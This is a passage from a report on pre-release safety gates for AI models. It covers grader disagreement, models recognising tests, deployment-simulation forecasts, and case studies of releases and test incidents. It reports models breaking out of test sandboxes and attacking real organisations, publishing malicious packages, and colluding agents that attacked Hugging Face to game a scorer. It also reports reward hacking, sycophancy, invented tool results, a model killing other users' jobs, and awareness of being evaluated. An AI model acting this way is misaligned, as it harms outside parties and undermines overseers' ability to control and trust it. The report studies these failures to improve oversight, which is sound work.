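Overall, changing the scoring method changed a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The typical spread (the median standard deviation) was 15.5 percentage points across scoring methods and 9.9 across prompts. The pattern held for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it "suggestive rather than conclusive" because their sample was small. Each scoring method combined a judge model, instructions, a scale and a threshold, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

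The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks whichever method was used. The ranks of those in the middle changed more, and one model adapted for finance moved nine places out of 13. This is a problem for release gates because successive versions of a product are often close in quality, so a change of grader could easily reverse their order.

Agreement also depended on the type of harm. Different benchmarks ranked the models similarly on fraud (an average correlation of 0.84) but not on privacy (0.29). Many of the disputed privacy prompts asked for explanations, such as how someone could misuse a surveillance camera, and the methods differed on whether they counted such explanations as harmful. The bank's privacy test largely avoids this problem because it checks whether the assistant revealed another customer's data. A bank that wanted to test for "inappropriate financial advice"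 would have to define that term much more carefully.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend publishing the judge model and its version, settings and instructions, the threshold, any example answers it received, and evidence that its judgments are accurate. All of this belongs in the gate record. They also recommend rechecking judges regularly, since a judge that worked on older models may not distinguish between newer ones. A developer that replaces its judge can also run the new judge on the previous model version's stored answers, so that the two versions' scores are comparable.

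### Models that recognise a test

Developers can fix the questions and the grader, but the model may still recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Depending on the model, a random test transcript was rated as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

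This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or act differently as a result. Developers often look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it there. Asking directly gives something closer to an upper limit on how often models recognise tests.

Testers have tried to make their scenarios more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied automated audits, in which one AI model invents a situation and plays the users and tools while the model under test responds. They gave the model under test pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which looked more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would choose the audit half the time. With ordinary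 audits, Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 10% of the time, Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%.

The researchers then had the auditing model draft several versions of each step, get criticism of them from a copy of the model under test, and use the most realistic version. The rates rose to 26%, 7% and 6%. Putting the model inside a real coding tool, with that tool's usual instructions, also helped in coding scenarios. Even the best of these audits were easy to tell from real use.

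When the audits were made more realistic, scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in the ordinary audits was drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator after finding blatant wrongdoing, and the more realistic audits had fewer such situations. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, refused openly harmful requests but went along with harm that came up gradually in routine work. Developers therefore can't correct for an unrealistic test by adjusting every model's score by the same amount.

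The evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more or less likely to treat a situation as a test. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction varied between models. Other researchers changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing remarks about testing in the models' reasoning.

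*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not explain the difference, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may both look like tests and prompt more caution. In one episode, the model suspected a test, guessed that the testers probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it. Overall, the benchmark found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes.

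### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode with simulated tools and no internet connection.

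They started from the summary of earlier work that the model relied on just before the attack, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. They let the model continue, and separately asked it whether the attack was within the rules and would harm anyone. With about four additions, Mythos 5 was already more likely than not to answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also had a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

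Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would cause real harm. All six could have passed a gate that only tested their answers about what they should do, so the gate for a product that carries out long tasks has to include such tasks.

The researchers also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a permitted target, to see how common the behaviour was. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than that target.

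| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
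| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models seem to have improved a great deal since Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the newer models behave better or are just better at spotting tests of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often.

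GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead be too high. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included the claim that its tools were returning made-up results, and it might have been more careful if it had treated the targets as real. Unlike the other model with no attacks, GPT-5.5 usually stopped because of practical obstacles, so an easier target might have produced a different result.

The researchers recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 had described a real person as a simulation in its reasoning. A gate could follow this advice by counting every failure, whether or not the model suspected a test. It could also report the rate of suspicion next to the pass rate, because a high rate would make a pass less convincing.

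### Test conditions for a uniform standard

These experiments strengthen the case for uniform conditions. A standard should fix the format, the grader and the scaffold before anyone sees the results.

Fixed conditions make two versions comparable even if the test doesn't resemble the product. A developer could test every version as a bare model with the same multiple-choice questions and still learn little about an assistant that searches documents and acts on customers' accounts. The bank should therefore test its assistant with the same system prompt, filters, document search and tools that it will have after release.

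This creates a problem for a standard that covers several companies, because their products have different scaffolds. The standard can set the same questions, grader and pass mark for every company, and require each one to test the configuration it will release. Scores will then reflect the whole product, which is what matters to customers, instead of the model alone. A company that changes its scaffold would have to test again, even if the model stayed the same.

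Some tests deliberately use conditions that differ from those after release. China's test, for example, scores the model's output before any filtering. The UK institute's cybersecurity test ran with internet access and without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Removing safeguards is a reasonable way to test what a model might do if they failed, but the resulting rate doesn't estimate what ordinary users will experience. Measuring both requires separate tests and a record of the configuration used in each.

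Developers can also check whether their tests look more artificial than real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with real traffic by how often the model's output mentions being tested. The rates were similar, except in tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, where the output sometimes remarked on the attempt. This check takes few resources, but it misses any recognition of testing that doesn't appear in the output.

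### How deployment simulation works

A more direct way to make tests resemble use is to build them from real conversations. OpenAI's researchers did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
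2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour, and freeze the resulting rates as a forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of real replies in the same way and compare the rates with the forecast.

The bank could similarly take last month's conversations in which customers reported fraud, cut each one off after the report, and see how the revised assistant replies. This would have revealed the password tips before any customer received them. Because the method tests only one reply, it could miss an assistant that starts well and goes wrong three messages later. OpenAI's researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but that was a preliminary result for ChatGPT.

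The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or conversations, such as hate, help with violence, or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of deception or poor conduct, such as inventing search results. An AI model graded all the replies.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers first registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They later improved the simulation and registered their main forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day. The forecasts for earlier models were entirely retrospective.

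Simulated conversations also looked much less like tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of test recognition, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. This was a favourable case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas in a real forecast the earlier replies come from an older model. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model affected how test-like a conversation looked even after they had replaced its last nine messages.

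### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual tests for harmful content reuse difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers compared how well these prompts and the simulation predicted whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with the next release. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and the difficult prompts did so in 54%.

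Those percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the difficult prompts 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed the difficult-prompt test, so the test couldn't predict any change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. The simulation still did better in both comparisons, but by a much smaller margin than in the headline percentages.

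Results on difficult prompts can mislead because those prompts are not typical of what users ask. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real use such failures fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. The simulation correctly predicted a fall.

The simulation also predicted specific rates, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

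| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

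The forecast for invented tool results would have been very useful in a release decision, since it predicted that the problem would triple. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, shows the danger of relying on a forecast. Its rate was predicted to fall but rose, to 21 times the predicted level. A gate with a pass mark of 10 cases per 100,000 would have let this fault through.

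The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, their worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They say they have since fixed the main mismatch, but only later forecasts can show how much this helps.

Across all 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every release, and any forecast that gets the common and rare ones roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

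The researchers' own main test led to a similar conclusion. They had predicted that the simulation would beat an assumption of no change. It did so for 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. It was better for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 more stable ones. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new version behaves differently, which is also when a gate matters most. But nobody knows in advance which categories will change, and a forecast that falsely predicts a change could block a sound release.

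The comparison with difficult prompts was more favourable to the simulation, which gave better rate estimates for 6 of 9 categories. The p-value was 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. But the researchers got this result after they had seen the outcomes and corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates, so they don't treat it as confirmation. The forecasts made before release gave a p-value of 0.13.

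Rates also changed while the same model was in use, and for the typical category they varied more during that time than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation, which is a good reason to put prompt changes through the gate as well. The researchers suspect their forecasts would improve if they used only the most recent conversations.

### Public conversations for outside testers

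Because outside testers can't usually see a company's conversations, the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The researchers used each of three newer models to regenerate the last reply in 100,000 conversations.

The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. They were still informative, correctly predicting which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which the graders used to detect deception. Without it, the average error for the deception categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance.

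A regulator could use this method to compare models from several companies on the same conversations. But OpenAI's researchers validated it only against ChatGPT, and WildChat came from earlier versions of the same service, so the method may work less well for other companies' models. An outside tester would need access to the model before release, and would still need the company to supply the actual rates after release to check the forecast.

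### What the forecasts leave out

The ChatGPT sample covered only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, the coding tool Codex, and all use through the API, which other companies use to build their products. A bank that pays to use OpenAI's model would therefore learn little from these rates about its own customers.

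Agents that act on outside systems are harder to simulate. A developer can't run an untested agent on live systems to see whether it does damage, so something has to imitate the systems' responses. The researchers tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using another AI model to simulate the tools. With no extra help for the simulator, GPT-5.4, acting as judge, mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. When the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to some services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a more capable judge might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

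OpenAI used the same AI graders before and after release, which also limits what a successful forecast proves. A grader that misses half of all deceptive replies will miss about half in both samples, so the forecast can still look accurate. The researchers had validated the graders for earlier releases, but the study shows only that OpenAI can often predict its graders' results. As an independent check, people could grade a sample of real replies without knowing the forecast.

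Even a perfect count of misbehaviour wouldn't measure harm. A needless request for confirmation wastes a few seconds, while one reply that helps someone plan an attack could lead to deaths. Conventional tests often have the same weakness. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

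They also found that 81% tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers. Simulating ordinary conversations can reveal problems that no test writer thought of. OpenAI's automated search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but the researchers established this only afterwards, and only for one fairly common fault.

Rare disasters are much harder to find this way. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting the estimate accordingly could help, but not if the failure depends on an ability that older models lacked, since users of those models would have had little reason to ask for it. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which nobody detects a model's dangerous capabilities before release.

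Developers therefore still need tests that deliberately provoke severe failures, even though such tests predict ordinary behaviour poorly and models often recognise them as tests. A gate could use simulated conversations to set limits on common faults and keep separate blocking tests for severe ones. It would also need to treat the two kinds of result differently, because developers can check a forecast about common faults within weeks of release, while a clean result on a test for rare catastrophes may go unchecked for years.

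## Case reports of releases that passed, were stopped or avoided the gate

Experiments can measure how well a test predicts behaviour, but not what a company does with the result shortly before a launch. The main evidence on that comes from published accounts of real releases. For a gate to reduce harm, the change must go through it, the tests must detect the problem, the result must change the decision, and the fix must work. Each of these steps has succeeded in some cases and failed in others. Companies wrote most of the accounts about their own products, often after something had gone wrong.

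### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through pre-release testing.

The update combined changes that used more user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

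OpenAI then ran automated tests of the new version's maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly dealt with malicious users trying to do direct harm. Expert staff also talked to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some thought its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

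OpenAI gave its good quantitative results more weight than a vague unease about the update, and rolled it out on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI gives no estimate of how many the update harmed, or how badly.

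The update went through the gate, but the formal tests missed the fault. The user trial was particularly unlikely to catch it because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both as part of the model's training and as part of how it judged the trial. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both. The expert testers noticed something wrong, but this didn't change the decision to release the update.

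OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. That is probably right, but one case can't show how much weight testers' doubts deserve. OpenAI doesn't report how often its experts have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they have doubts about half of all updates, holding back all of those would block many good releases. A company could learn how well doubts predict problems by recording each tester's opinion before launch and comparing it with what happened afterwards.

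OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and trial users are happy. It also said it would add a testing phase with volunteers for some updates, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI had expected this update to be too minor to announce, and concluded that no launch is small.

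Little public evidence shows whether these changes worked. OpenAI doesn't seem to have named a launch that one of the new behaviour tests stopped. Its later deployment simulations tracked deception and emotional dependence, so it was measuring more by 2026. But one of the tracked faults, presenting claims as fact when the model had reason to think them false, was more common in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2. OpenAI may have considered the increase acceptable, but without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the new rule failed or the model passed it.

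### Grok's unreviewed prompt

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited its system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

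xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that violated its policies, but didn't reveal what had happened to the people involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company also admitted that the change had skipped its normal code review, as BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reported.

The prompt edit didn't go through xAI's tests, so their quality didn't matter. Even a simple test would probably have caught the fault, because it appeared in answers to ordinary questions. A rule that applies only to new models would also have missed the edit, since it changed only the prompt.

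xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out. Two unauthorised prompt changes in about three months suggest that any repairs after the first were inadequate. After the second, xAI promised safeguards to stop employees changing the prompt without a review, and began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Publication helps outsiders to notice a suspicious instruction, but it doesn't prove that the published prompt is the one in use, and it may come too late to prevent harm. A stronger repair would make the software refuse any prompt that lacks a recorded approval.

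The only account of what happened comes from xAI, and calling the edit "unauthorised" is convenient for the company because it blames an individual. The Decoder also reported that Grok had questioned the historical consensus on how many people were killed in the Holocaust. xAI didn't clarify whether the May edit had caused that too. A public gate record for each prompt would let outsiders check.

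### Flaws that government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have both tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. In September 2025 the two companies published the testers' findings.

In May 2025, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against people who want to make biological weapons. The testing continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for the user, and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining its filters.

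CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about 50% of the time. CAISI had early access to the product, but it did this testing on the version already on sale, so the agent had passed the gate at launch with the flaws still in it. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

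Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI and AISI tested several versions of the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. They found vulnerabilities before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them, and one led it to redesign the filters' architecture to deal with a class of attacks. The article doesn't give the total number of vulnerabilities or list which ones the testers found before release.

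These cases are good evidence that outside testers can find serious problems and that companies will fix them. OpenAI reports that UK AISI believes the collaboration substantially strengthened the safeguards. By the end, anyone trying to develop an attack that bypassed all of them would have triggered many warnings in the process. UK AISI and NIST, which houses CAISI, both confirmed that the work took place but referred readers to the companies' posts for details.

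Neither post mentions a launch that the company delayed or cancelled because of a finding. OpenAI deliberately didn't tie UK AISI's testing to a single launch, and it argues that continuing collaborations can achieve more than one-off tests before release. The cases therefore support giving skilled testers good access and fixing what they find, which a company can do without a gate. A gate should also ensure that the release waits if the fix isn't ready, but the posts don't show that happening.

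It is also hard to estimate harm from the number of flaws. The testers had internal documents and versions of the models with fewer safeguards, and OpenAI turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers would have found some of the flaws much more slowly, or not at all.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but kept it from the general public because its tests showed that the model was unusually good at hacking. According to Anthropic's system card, a public report on a model's tests and known risks, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It solved all 35 challenges in a standard cybersecurity test on each of ten attempts. Outside testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which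 they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed in a simulation of industrial control equipment. The simulated networks lacked many defences that real ones have.

Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. This is the clearest example here of a test result changing a release decision, but no pass mark required it. According to Anthropic's system card, the restriction wasn't required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework, and Anthropic's overall assessment under that policy was that catastrophic risks remained low. Another company with the same results and a similar policy could have released the model to everyone.

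Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in under two months. Finding flaws improves security only once they are fixed, and Anthropic describes checking, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck. It doesn't report how many have been fixed. The browser maker Mozilla reported patching 271 flaws it found with the model.

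Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat got access to the model on the day it was announced, despite the limited release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly didn't use the model for attacks, and Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating. David Lindner, a security executive quoted in the article, called a leak nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

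Some people doubted the danger was as great as Anthropic claimed. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, a direct competitor, called the announcement "fear-based marketing". The software developer Simon Willison found the risks credible and thought giving security teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. The number of flaws supports Willison's view, but the figure comes from Anthropic, and a company can benefit from publicity about a model too powerful to sell.

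The restriction didn't last long. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. It wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that this was less than three months after Anthropic had considered existing safeguards insufficient. (The government-ordered withdrawal came three days after the launch.)

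Anthropic may have finished the safeguards during that week, or it may have decided that less robust ones would do. A pass mark for safeguards, set in April, would have shown which. The restriction gave defenders about two months to fix their software. Even with a pass mark, it would be hard to say how much harm the restriction prevented, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with the model in that time.

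### Failures inside the company

Mythos Preview also went through an earlier gate, before Anthropic's own staff could use it widely. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as its training tests looked acceptable. This time it restricted the model to a small group for 24 hours while specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments. They found no evidence that the model had consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Wider internal use began on 24 February.

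Staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a sealed computer and send a message to a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down everyone else's similar jobs too. It also published internal technical material against a user's wishes.

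The 24-hour review had missed the worst of this behaviour, and Anthropic later identified several reasons. The behaviour was rare and tended to appear in long working sessions, which are hard to imitate in automated tests. A small group of testers couldn't try as many kinds of task as the whole staff would. The short deadline also encouraged them to look for blatant failures. Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it with future models. Its monitoring of internal use exposed the problems, and it adjusted the model's training before partners received the final version. It reports that this version behaves much better, though the tendencies haven't disappeared completely.

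Checks during training can also catch problems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by gaming the training process instead of doing the task. Anthropic returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training tasks. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

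But even with these checks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. As with GPT-4o, a test detected the problem but the result didn't change the decision. Unlike in the GPT-4o case, the warnings came from software and people overruled them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Testing a model can cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they can exploit software flaws. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat.

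The evaluation organisation METR sent two staff to OpenAI to investigate, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Some agents took charge and assigned work to others. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

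The agents didn't need to do this. They had already worked out how to produce answers that would pass, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. METR's understanding is that OpenAI hadn't included that check.

A gate at public release could not have prevented this break-in, because the harm to Hugging Face came from the kind of test that a gate relies on and did not depend on whether OpenAI released the internal model. OpenAI has also disclosed that its models sometimes exceeded the permitted scope of a UK AISI cybersecurity test that began on 25 July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that, after agents breached OpenAI's research environment, the company began using AI models to search its systems for weaknesses, among other changes.

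### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

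In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access and that it had to retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside company had built the tests, and a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet.

| Model | What it did | When it saw signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target; took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data | Assumed the company was part of the exercise and continued |
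| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran; used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Concluded that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task | Not yet investigated in depth |

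Neither Anthropic nor the first two victims it reached had noticed the break-ins, even though Anthropic's test logs recorded them. Anthropic didn't find the January incident with Opus 4.6 until August. It had been running automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. A complete audit trail is of limited use for a release decision if nobody reads it beforehand.

Anthropic acknowledges that its other pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real, and it has now added one. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. In UK AISI's simulated challenges, which each had a permitted target, the same two models'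 rates were 1% or lower. Because the results differ so much, neither can be taken as the models' general rate of misbehaviour.

Anthropic also paused its cybersecurity tests while it improved the security around them. It added a filter that blocks escape attempts as they happen, ends the test and alerts a person. Outside testers who work with unreleased models and reduced safeguards must now agree to practices that include confirming that the environment is sealed, checking that the task is possible, stating what is in scope and monitoring the model throughout.

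These measures amount to a separate gate for the test environment. A uniform standard that applied only at public release wouldn't require them, and it wouldn't cover a model's training or use by staff either. To cover these risks, a developer needs checks before each new kind of access, ending with public release.

### Missing cases

A single case report can show that a type of failure is possible. For example, an update that flattered users showed that a version can pass every formal test and still misbehave, and a prompt released without review showed that staff can bypass a gate. But case reports can't show how often either happens, because companies and journalists don't publish a representative sample of cases.

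Many of a gate's successes never become public, because nobody outside the company has any reason to hear about a fault that an engineer fixed the day before launch. Suppose a gate stops 90 of 100 harmful changes. Users notice five of the ten that get through, and the company writes about two of the 90 it stopped. The public record then contains five failures and two successes, so a gate that stops 90% of harmful changes appears to stop less than a third of them. If a company publicised its successes and kept quiet about its failures, the gate would instead look more effective than it is.

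Unreported failures are just as hard to count. Anthropic looked for its incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one, and its first search missed the January case. Any other developers that have reported nothing similar may have had no such incidents or may not have looked.

Even a well-documented case can be misleading. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It was somewhat reassured that its most recent model had stopped when it identified the target as real. By September it had rerun the research model from various points in the transcript, and the attack continued in most reruns, so the restraint may have been luck. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning in the models, and concedes that it relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning.

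Outside investigators help, but they depend on the company for access. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the scope and could redact the report, although METR states that the report notes any important redaction. The scope left out OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and earlier incidents in training. The team also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR also acknowledges that it worried its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

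METR has since called for fuller investigations to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes address that cause. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months. They would make individual cases more reliable as evidence, but not more representative.

Anthropic's first review is unusual because it gives the total number of runs. Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Many of the runs may have had no working internet connection, so this rate doesn't measure how often a model will attack when it has the opportunity. It also isn't a failure rate for release gates, which would require counting every version that went through a gate and recording what each did afterwards.

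## Reviews of whether developers follow their gates and the law

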